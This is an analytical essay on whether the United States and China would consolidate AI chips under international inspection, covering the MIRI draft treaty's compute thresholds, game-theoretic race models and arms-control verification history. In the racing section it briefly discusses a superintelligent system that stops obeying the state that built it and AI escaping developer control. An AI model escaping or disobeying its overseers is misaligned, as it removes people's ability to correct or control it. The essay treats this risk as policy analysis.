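# Would the United States, China and other states give up control of their AI compute?

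## What consolidation would ask of a state, and what counts as feasible

Consolidation is a proposed form of AI arms control. States would move nearly all of their AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models, into a limited number of declared data centres, where foreign or international inspectors could check which chips are present and what they are doing. Its advocates see it as a way to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they think nobody yet knows how to build safely. The proposal draws on nuclear safeguards and US-Soviet missile treaties. It would have to bind the United States and China first, since they lead the field and have the most to give up. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about the risks of AI but had not agreed to limit anyone's chips.

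*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed version of consolidation as a model treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published it in November 2025. The MIRI draft agreement helps show what consolidation means in practice because it contains numbers.

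### Why chips are a handle

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of internal values, called weights, through an enormous amount of arithmetic. Engineers count this arithmetic in FLOP, or single operations, and call the capacity to perform it compute. Compute is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about a thousand trillion operations a second, so any stock of chips can be expressed as a number of H100-equivalents. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 would need nearly a century to do this, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel.

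*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy. A government therefore has its best chance of preventing a dangerous model before the model exists, while the developer still needs an industrial site. Such sites are hard to hide. Each H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a campus of 100,000 uses some 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and its substations and waste heat show up in satellite images. Chip production also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. China's own supply chain is a growing exception.

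Limits on compute become less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold each year, while Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP could, in a little over four years, produce a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train now. For this reason, the draft also restricts research into better training methods and better chips.

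### What the draft would require

Training runs fall into three bands. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10^24, training is banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Further training of existing models has a lower ceiling of 10^23. These limits would restrict current development immediately, because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models for customers.

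To enforce the limits, states would put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft likens them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The number follows from how long a hidden cluster would take to do something prohibited. Scher and colleagues assume chips working at half their peak speed in a low-precision format, which gives these times:

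| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |

States would have 120 days to find, list and consolidate their clusters, although an appendix to the draft allows two years to find the smallest. Large data centres would stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move them.

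Scher and colleagues considered tracking only new chips, which would be far easier, but rejected it because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small a share of the world's stock they become. They also say that consolidation might no longer be needed once chips can report reliably on their own use. They estimate that this capability would take two to five years to develop, plus further time to build or refit the hardware. Until then, inspectors need to know where the chips are and be able to reach them.

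The authors acknowledge that consolidation would require a state to forgo useful AI capabilities, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and impose losses on its industry and financial markets. The United States would also give up its technological lead.

### Four degrees of surrender

Giving up control of compute can mean declaring chips, admitting inspectors, moving chips, or letting another party hold them or switch them off. A government might accept some of these measures and refuse the rest. The harm from each measure would also depend on the site, which could range from a university's cluster of 100 H100-equivalents to a company's campus of 100,000.

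**Declaring** means giving the other parties a register of every covered cluster, with its location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available and how they are connected. The state would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. This would reveal little new about the campus, because Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and many of the largest sites appear in public reports. A university's server room can't be identified from orbit, so a foreign government would learn of its 100 chips from the register or from sales records, but that information would have almost no military use. The register is useful mostly because a state that has signed a complete list cannot easily explain an unlisted cluster that is found later.

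**Admitting inspectors** is a much bigger concession. The draft provides for continuous on-site verification, and the possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters on power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check the declarations. Occasional visits would be useless at the campus, which could finish a prohibited run in a few hours. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to power down the chips and let inspectors confirm it. Barnett notes that this would eliminate the economic benefit of running existing models, which is the main reason to have a commercial campus. At the university, a prohibited run would take almost four months, so a monthly visit might catch it, but a large country has too many such clusters to station inspectors at all of them.

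That shortage is the reason for **moving chips**, which shifts the burden to small owners. The campus could be converted in place if its operator can secure it. For clusters under 1,000 H100-equivalents, the draft's appendix makes relocation compulsory, while the commentary on the treaty text says only that it may be necessary. The university would still own its 100 chips, and its researchers would use them remotely, as cloud computing customers do now. The US government might use its power to take private property for public purposes, for which the Constitution requires compensation. These changes would inconvenience a laboratory but matter little to a state as long as the chips stayed on its territory, because a government that changed its mind could expel the inspectors and resume using the campus.

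**Handing over the switch** removes that way back. The draft does this only in part. One of its possible verification methods would let the council that runs the agreement deactivate chips remotely. The council's two initial members, the United States and China, act by consensus, so on a literal reading either could block an order against its own chips, but no other state could. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out: killswitches that each side installs in the other's data centres, chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licence, and hosting chips in third countries where others could confiscate or destroy them.

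Plan A, a rival design, relies on such devices. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published it in July 2026 as a scenario in which the United States and China move their chips to sites that both countries may audit. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. An American company's campus would then run only while China kept sending them. If China stopped because of a dispute, the university's 100 chips in the same facility would shut down with the rest, even though the university had no part in the dispute.

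### Four senses of feasible

People who call consolidation unrealistic mean different things. Some doubt that inspectors could catch a determined cheat. That is a technical question, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) rightly separates it from the political question of whether states would accept the monitoring that verification needs. The political question can have four different answers.

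"Feasible" may mean that today's leaders would sign. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, thinks they are unlikely to accept such intrusive verification now. It may also mean that leaders would sign if they came to believe certain things, above all that continued development could end in extinction. Barnett's analysis uses this second sense. He asks what governments could still do if they came to judge the risk unacceptable, so his answer can be encouraging even when no government holds that view.

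A plan that satisfies a president can also fail at home. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and resistance to grow as economies and armies come to depend on AI. Treaties that constrain private firms also need domestic law. Congress passed a separate act in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even a signed agreement might not last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that the START treaties on nuclear arms held for decades before the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

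States can sign an agreement that later fails even though nobody cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how, using the case of two rival powers that pause frontier development. Both gain because the pause lowers the risk of catastrophe and the costs of racing, but each is also tempted to advance in secret while the other stands still. Monitoring deters cheating as long as the side that discovers it still has time to respond. The shorter that time, the more monitoring is needed, and neither side will spend more on monitoring than the pause is worth to it.

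In Gan's example, the weaker power would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader when the pause begins, and cooperation is worthwhile for as long as that figure stays above 6.89 months. But both sides keep building data centres during the pause. With compute doubling every six months, the time a secret effort would need to reach the frontier falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and to 5.74 months by month 24. From month 18.9 the two powers can no longer sustain the agreement, even though both were right to sign it. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones that date to month 31.8, which is still short of the five years that the pause in Plan A is supposed to last. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

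The dates deserve little weight, since Gan assumes what each country has to gain and takes several inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenarios. The model also counts the resources used for monitoring but not the harm from exposed secrets, so a real agreement might end earlier. The mechanism is more persuasive than the dates. It depends on compute growing throughout the pause, so limiting that growth would help the agreement last longer. The MIRI draft would allow the council to do this by capping the yearly production of AI chips, but a cap would add another concession that leaders must accept on the first day.

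Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues made the opposite trade, and their draft leaves AI chips running under supervision. This lets existing AI services continue but gives other states much less time to react to a breakout, meaning a return to prohibited development. If states instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues describe their choice as a balance between political viability and efficacy, and acknowledge that they may not have struck it well.

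Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) agree with their critics about today's leaders. They wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. When the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote in the abstract that the political will did not exist. Plan A avoids this difficulty by assuming that American leaders make only good choices. Its forecasters try to show only that China and other states would plausibly go along.

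Scher and colleagues claim that if people, including world leaders, understood the risk, they would have the will to act, because even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate them. Until then, they suggest a staged path that begins with less demanding steps. MIRI adds that many policies gain political will quite suddenly, and that a near miss, a surge of public support or better understanding among policymakers could bring this about. But a risk that should motivate leaders might not be enough to make them act. A president who accepted the 10 per cent figure would still have to believe that the rival accepted it too, find the votes at home, and expect the agreement to outlast the government that signed it.

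## The argument that giving up compute means giving up power

Even a government that feared superintelligence might refuse to give up control of its chips, because its rival could keep some back. This is the main national-security objection to consolidation, and it runs as follows:

1. Compute is a decisive source of military and economic strength.
2. A rival that signed an agreement could secretly keep some of its compute, or rebuild it later.
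3. A state that halts while its rival cheats ends up worse off than a state that races.
4. Therefore no responsible government should consent.

### What officials say

American officials talk mostly about strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Donald Trump's proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as one of several signs of a race narrative in Washington. In clips played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to keep the American lead over a China that is "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Vice President JD Vance told the radio host Glenn Beck that dominance in AI is critical for military defence, according to The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. When Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026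 to alert each other to serious AI incidents, Trump added that he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Vance came closer to making the full argument in May 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). They discussed whether the government could pause AI development if the technology began to escape human control. Vance did not dismiss the idea, but he asked whether China would pause too. Unlike the slogans, his question concerns a case in which the danger is already clear.

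Chinese officials have not made the argument so bluntly. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in the paper, calls the story that China is racing "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But public silence is weak evidence of what China's leaders think. Alibaba's chief executive has also announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

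The nearest Chinese counterpart is a military concept that Chinese strategists call "asymmetric strategic stability". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of proposals for an American race to superintelligence, describes it as the view that China is safe as long as China and the United States remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, even if their arsenals are unequal. An American superintelligence that could disable China's weapons would end that safety. A Chinese government could therefore object to consolidation for the same reason as an American one, because it might lose its deterrent if the other side cheated.

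### How far power depends on compute

Chips run the AI that a state's economy and armed forces use now, and they might also let the state build superintelligence before anyone else. The MIRI draft would leave existing models running under supervision, so a state that signed it would mostly give up the chance to build something stronger. How much power the state would lose depends on which of these uses matters more.

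Chips are one of several inputs to AI in everyday use, but some analysts put them at the centre. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, interviewed in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*, focuses on how compute shapes the global balance of power. Sebastian Mallaby, on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The AI Trilemma*, thinks the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. By that measure, China's shortage of chips might matter less than its advantages in energy and deployment, which Kyle Chan of Brookings discusses in Interesting Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026). Washington has not consistently treated chips as decisive either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls, and it lets Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

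The claim about superintelligence is much stronger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects it to give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman point out that this would happen only if military capability jumped so fast that other states could neither copy the system nor stop it in time, and if the system could defeat nuclear deterrents. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up with projects of their own. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that deterrents would be defeated, arguing that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. Other writers expect spies to erase any lead quickly.

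Algorithms are steadily improving, which further complicates the premise that giving up compute means giving up power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that, in the long run, better algorithms will make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware. If power depends more on ideas and skilled people than on chips, a state gives up less by consolidating its chips, but it is also less protected when a rival does the same.

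Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that some governments might see an advantage in cheating. They worry about training runs spread over many sites, because several clusters of around 5,000 chips might together do the work of one large data centre.

A rival that could cheat would not necessarily want to. The technology writer Alvin Wang Graylin, in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, rejects the belief that China would carry on if the United States slowed down. A government needs more than his confidence before it acts, especially if it would stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint halt removes that problem, provided each side would rather keep the agreement than break it.

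### Whether winning would make a state safe

Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are well-informed, rational actors that put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that, if they are true, a race would be extremely dangerous.

One danger of the race is war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. A rival that didn't understand the stakes would not attack, but it would not be racing either, so the leader would have no need to hurry. The leader is unlikely to be able to hide such a large project. A rival that expected to win the race might also hold back, but it would have to be so close behind that the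 leader had no time to spare for safety.

The winner might also lose control of its system. A system that can defeat every army is an existential threat to the state that built it if it stops obeying. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which is when methods of control are most likely to fall behind. Competition also pulls resources away from work on control. Even an obedient system would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power at home, and Katzke and Futerman think this would probably destroy the liberal democracy that an American project was meant to defend. The threat to democracy matters less to Chinese leaders, though they could still fear a coup.

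Aschenbrenner answers that a lead improves safety, because the leader could use part of it to slow down at the critical moment and work on AI control. If the lead is only six months, as Scher and colleagues suggest, the leader would have little time for this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China would have to refrain from a preventive war, and that Washington would have to want to use its lead for safety, a subject in which the Trump administration has shown little interest.

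The same paper gives reasons to doubt the danger of war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that look harmless. Either might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The danger of losing control of AI exists even if nobody attacks, so it is the better argument against racing. But the strength of that argument depends on how likely loss of control is, which Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate.

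They also show why a government that cares about survival might race anyway. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If Washington considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. If an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent, Washington would hold back instead.

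### A worked example

The objection treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to the think tank's own work in the 1950s. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* and a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reject this description. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the race as a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and defects only if it expects the other to defect.

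An example with invented numbers shows what separates the two games. Let winning the race be worth 1 to a state, losing it 0, a catastrophe −4, and a halt that both sides keep 0.5. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if both race, and *q* the chance if one races alone. It is reasonable to make *q* smaller, since a state with no competitor has less reason to cut corners. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win. This gives three formulas:

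- A state that races against a racing rival expects (1 − *p*) × 0.5 − 4*p*, which is 0.5 − 4.5*p*.
- A state that races alone expects (1 − *q*) × 1 − 4*q*, which is 1 − 5*q*.
- A state that halts while its rival races expects (1 − *q*) × 0 − 4*q*, which is −4*q*.

Two sets of risks give the following payoffs:

| Risk of catastrophe | Own choice | If the rival halts | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
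| *p* = 0.10, *q* = 0.05 | Halt | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| | Race | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| *p* = 0.20, *q* = 0.15 | Halt | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| | Race | 0.25 | −0.40 |

At the lower risk, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing yields 0.75 rather than 0.50 if the rival halts, and 0.05 rather than −0.20 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and expect 0.05 each, when a mutual halt would have given them 0.50. Even a government that was certain of its rival's good faith would race, because racing yields more against a rival that halts.

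The higher risk produces an assurance game. If the rival races, racing is still better, at −0.40 against −0.60 for halting. But if the rival halts, halting is now worth 0.50 and racing only 0.25. The best choice depends on the probability *t* that the government assigns to its rival halting. Halting is worth 0.50*t* − 0.60(1 − *t*), and racing is worth 0.25*t* − 0.40(1 − *t*). The two are equal when 0.45*t* = 0.20, so halting is better once *t* exceeds about 44 per cent.

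In both games, a state whose rival cheats does worse than it would have done by racing, so the objection's third premise is true. But the objection's conclusion follows only in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, which applies at the higher risk, a responsible government should consent if it has enough confidence in the other side. Vance's question about China belongs to the assurance game, because he would have no need to ask it if he believed that racing was best whatever China did.

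A government moves from one game to the other when its belief about the risk changes. With these payoffs, it switches when it puts *q* above 10 per cent, because racing alone is then worth less than the 0.50 it gets from a kept halt. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They were not estimating the risk of a race by one state, so their answers are only loosely comparable to *q*. If *q* stays at 15 per cent and *p* rises above about 24 per cent, halting becomes the better choice even if the rival races, so the decision no longer depends on trust.

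The more a government fears defeat, the more it must trust its rival before it halts. In the Cold War, some people thought it "better dead than Red". If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, so that both count as −4, the higher-risk case remains an assurance game, but halting is the better choice only when a state is about 89 per cent sure that its rival will halt too. A government could agree that racing is terribly dangerous and still refuse to halt if it saw only a two-in-three chance that its rival would do the same.

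Monitoring can sustain a halt even in the prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone cannot. Suppose inspectors have some chance of detecting cheating early enough for the other state to rejoin the race on equal terms. A state that cheats gets 0.05 if it is caught in time and 0.75 if it is not. Once the chance of catching it in time exceeds about 36 per cent, cheating yields less on average than the 0.50 from keeping the halt. Each government would then want to comply if it expected the other to comply.

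### What larger models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Developers in their model choose how much care to take over safety, and those who take less move faster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises the model's main lesson as that competition makes a catastrophe more likely, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress can do so too. Adding competitors also raises the risk. A state has more reason to cut corners when it can see its rival just behind than when it is unsure of its position. This is a problem for consolidation, because a register of chips would let each side see roughly where the other stands.

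Roussel and colleagues change the model in two ways. States choose simply between racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, which removes the risk. A catastrophe can also be worse than winning is good. The result depends on four quantities: the leader's advantage, how much the winner gains over the loser, uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and the cost of catastrophe, measured in units of a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, their formulas give these ranges:

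- When a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 safe wins, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers the limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins. If one state is stronger and would win 90 per cent of the time when both made the same choice, it prefers a mutual pause however little harm a catastrophe would do. But its rival will use the pause to catch up unless the harm from a catastrophe would be more than about 3.7 times the value of a safe win.

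The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its risk figures are assumptions. It also treats pausing as completely safe, which may overstate the benefit of a halt if someone else is still working in secret. Its more durable finding is that self-interest does not always favour racing. RAND researchers have reached mixed results. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) takes into account what states earn along the way and what they believe about costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

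Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent confident that its rival will too, so they say verification could be far from perfect. But the threshold is this low because they chose payoffs in which a state that falls behind does only slightly worse than it would if both raced. Elsewhere they treat falling under a rival's power as a worst case, equal to human extinction. That assumption raised the confidence needed to 89 per cent in the worked example.

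Their conclusion also applies to a narrower measure than consolidation, a ban on superintelligence projects. They think a ban could work because these projects would be separate from civilian AI and no economy would yet depend on them. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. Consolidation would also cover the chips that companies and armed forces already rely on. A government could accept the trust-dilemma argument and still judge the drawbacks of consolidation too great, especially the risk that inspectors might expose military secrets.

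A government that rejects both racing and a halt could strengthen its defences instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare defences against adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, however fast AI progresses. That might reduce what a state loses if its rival gets ahead, and so make it less afraid that the rival will cheat on an agreement. It would do little about an AI system that escaped its developer's control.

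### When the two governments disagree about the risk

In these models, both governments usually see the same danger. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, though they expect them to matter. In the worked example, they seem to matter a great deal. Suppose one government believes in the higher risks and the other in the lower ones. The government that believes in the lower risks will race whatever happens. The other would keep a halt, but it can foresee that its rival won't, so it races too, expecting −0.40 when a halt would have been worth 0.50.

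Two alarmed governments can also fail to halt if neither knows whether the other is alarmed. Suppose each puts the chance that the other is alarmed at 60 per cent, and the chance that an alarmed rival would halt at 70 per cent. Each then sees a 42 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.7) that the other will halt. That is below the 44 per cent it needs, so both race, although both would have kept an agreement.

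Talking about the danger should help, but each government has reasons to distrust what the other says. A government gains by exaggerating the risk if it wants its rival to slow down, and Beijing could see a warning from Washington as an attempt to protect the American lead. Evidence that each side can check would be more convincing. Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to use their new dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's word for AI in general, to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges do not limit anyone's chips, but they could show each government what worries the other.

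Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are already starting to see loss of control as more harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and the AI safety institutes founded after it. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration made "global AI dominance" its aim, and none of it measures what China's leaders believe.

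The alarmed government could also pay the calmer one to stop. In the example, the calmer side would gain 0.25 by racing alone instead of keeping a halt, so it would want at least that much to stop. The alarmed side values the change from a mutual race to a mutual halt at 0.90, so the two could agree on a payment between those amounts. The alarmed government would have to pay in instalments and stop paying if inspectors found a breach, or its rival could take the money and race. It would also have to guess whether its rival was really calm, since a frightened government could hide its fear to get a larger payment.

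## Inspection and military secrets

Monitoring could sustain a halt between governments that do not trust each other, but only if each admits the other's inspectors. A government that does not intend to cheat may still refuse, because inspectors who can spot a forbidden training run can also see other things. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limits on arms of any kind. They think fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why agreements are so rare, since a state can prove its compliance by giving its rival enough access. But the same access could help the rival win a war or an arms race.

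### How much monitoring a deal can bear

In the model, two states bargain repeatedly over a dispute, and one of them could arm. The other either offers a settlement or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The state that could arm decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest secretly in weapons, which costs money and may fail. If it invests, its rival may detect this through its own intelligence gathering, and is more likely to do so if inspectors are in the country.

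Monitoring must be good enough to deter secret arming, which means that the risk of losing the benefits of the deal must outweigh the expected gain from the weapons, less their cost. But monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to use what it learns to attack or rearm than to keep the deal. The first requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring and the second sets a maximum, so no deal is possible if the minimum is higher than the maximum. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China could.

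In the lower-risk race of the worked example, a halt was worth 0.50 to each state, and cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of catching it in time exceeded about 36 per cent. Suppose that access good enough for a 30 per cent chance already let the inspecting state learn so much that it expected more than 0.50 from breaking the deal. No level of access would then both deter cheating and keep the inspecting state in the deal. If inspections revealed less, so that breaking the deal became worthwhile only at a 60 per cent chance, any level between about 36 and 60 per cent would do both.

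In this model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, no matter how quickly one side could arm or how slowly the other could respond. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of the race.

### Three attempts at arms control

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races that together account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

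Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to enter them, but he also lived there. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Nearly all the obstruction happened at sites like these. American officials took it as evidence that he had weapons to hide, and the two countries went to war in 2003.

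Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them under construction. They could not agree on limits for armies or air forces. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so verification would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would find out how far its military stocks had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France learned of this, Britain's promise to defend it against Germany would lose its value.

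The third case, the Cold War, includes a success. In talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anytime, anywhere, then realised it couldn't accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radar. The two sides narrowed the inspections and signed a treaty in 1987. American negotiators had devised a sensor for a missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, which inspectors could expose without much harm to Soviet power.

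The British evidence is especially convincing because ministers and admirals stated the fear in their own papers. The Soviet side is harder to judge because fewer internal records are available. The three cases show that the trade-off has blocked agreements both sides had reason to want, and that better-designed inspections can remove it. Three cases are too few to show how often it is the decisive obstacle.

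### Where AI chips belong

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. They ask how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, given a technology's physical appearance, the way states develop and deploy it, and the speed of converting it. They also ask how far the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy, which depends on its range of uses and the cost of each extra unit. When uses look alike, inspectors need more access. When a technology is everywhere, that access exposes more unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period, and these cases are typical:

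| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: limits checked by intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, anti-satellite weapons: no limits agreed |

They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there, on biological weapons, has no verification system. They expect military AI to fall there too. They do not classify AI chips, because their data exclude components such as microprocessors, but their criteria can be applied to chips.

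The uses of AI chips are very hard to tell apart. The same H100 can run a customer-service chatbot, analyse spy photographs or help train a forbidden model, and its operator can switch between these jobs by loading different software. The MIRI draft would bind both armies and companies, so inspectors would not always need to separate military from civilian work. They would still need to separate forbidden training from permitted use, which is nearly as hard from outside. The most useful physical difference is that a large training run needs fast connections between many chips, while answering users' questions does not.

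AI chips are also spread widely among companies, universities, armed forces and intelligence services, and one chip costs about $30,000. The MIRI draft would cover every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and consolidation on that scale falls in the dead zone. An agreement limited to the sites of the largest training runs might fall outside it. Those sites are few and very expensive, which makes them more like nuclear plants, where states have accepted intrusive inspections. However, they also serve ordinary customers.

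A technology that states can't agree to limit at first may become easier to limit later. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch sites. The superpowers then agreed to limits on missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe credit the changes in the rockets. The second explanation is more useful for AI, because satellites can't show what a chip is computing. Governments could deliberately make permitted chips different from restricted ones, for example by developing chips that run models but can't train them. Scher and Thiergart list such chips among the measures that need an early start.

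Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it defeats the purpose of an agreement meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### What an inspector could learn

An inspector with full access to a data centre might learn several kinds of secret:

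- **Model weights.** A thief would get the finished model without the cost of training it.
- **Training code and data.** These could save a rival years of research.
- **Military and intelligence work.** The jobs on the chips could reveal targets, plans, sources and the limits of a state's abilities.
- **Customers' data.** A commercial site may hold trade secrets and personal records from many countries.
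- **The number and condition of the chips.** A count could expose a shortage, and serial numbers could show which chips had evaded export controls.
- **The site itself.** Its layout, power supply and security would help a saboteur or someone planning a missile strike.

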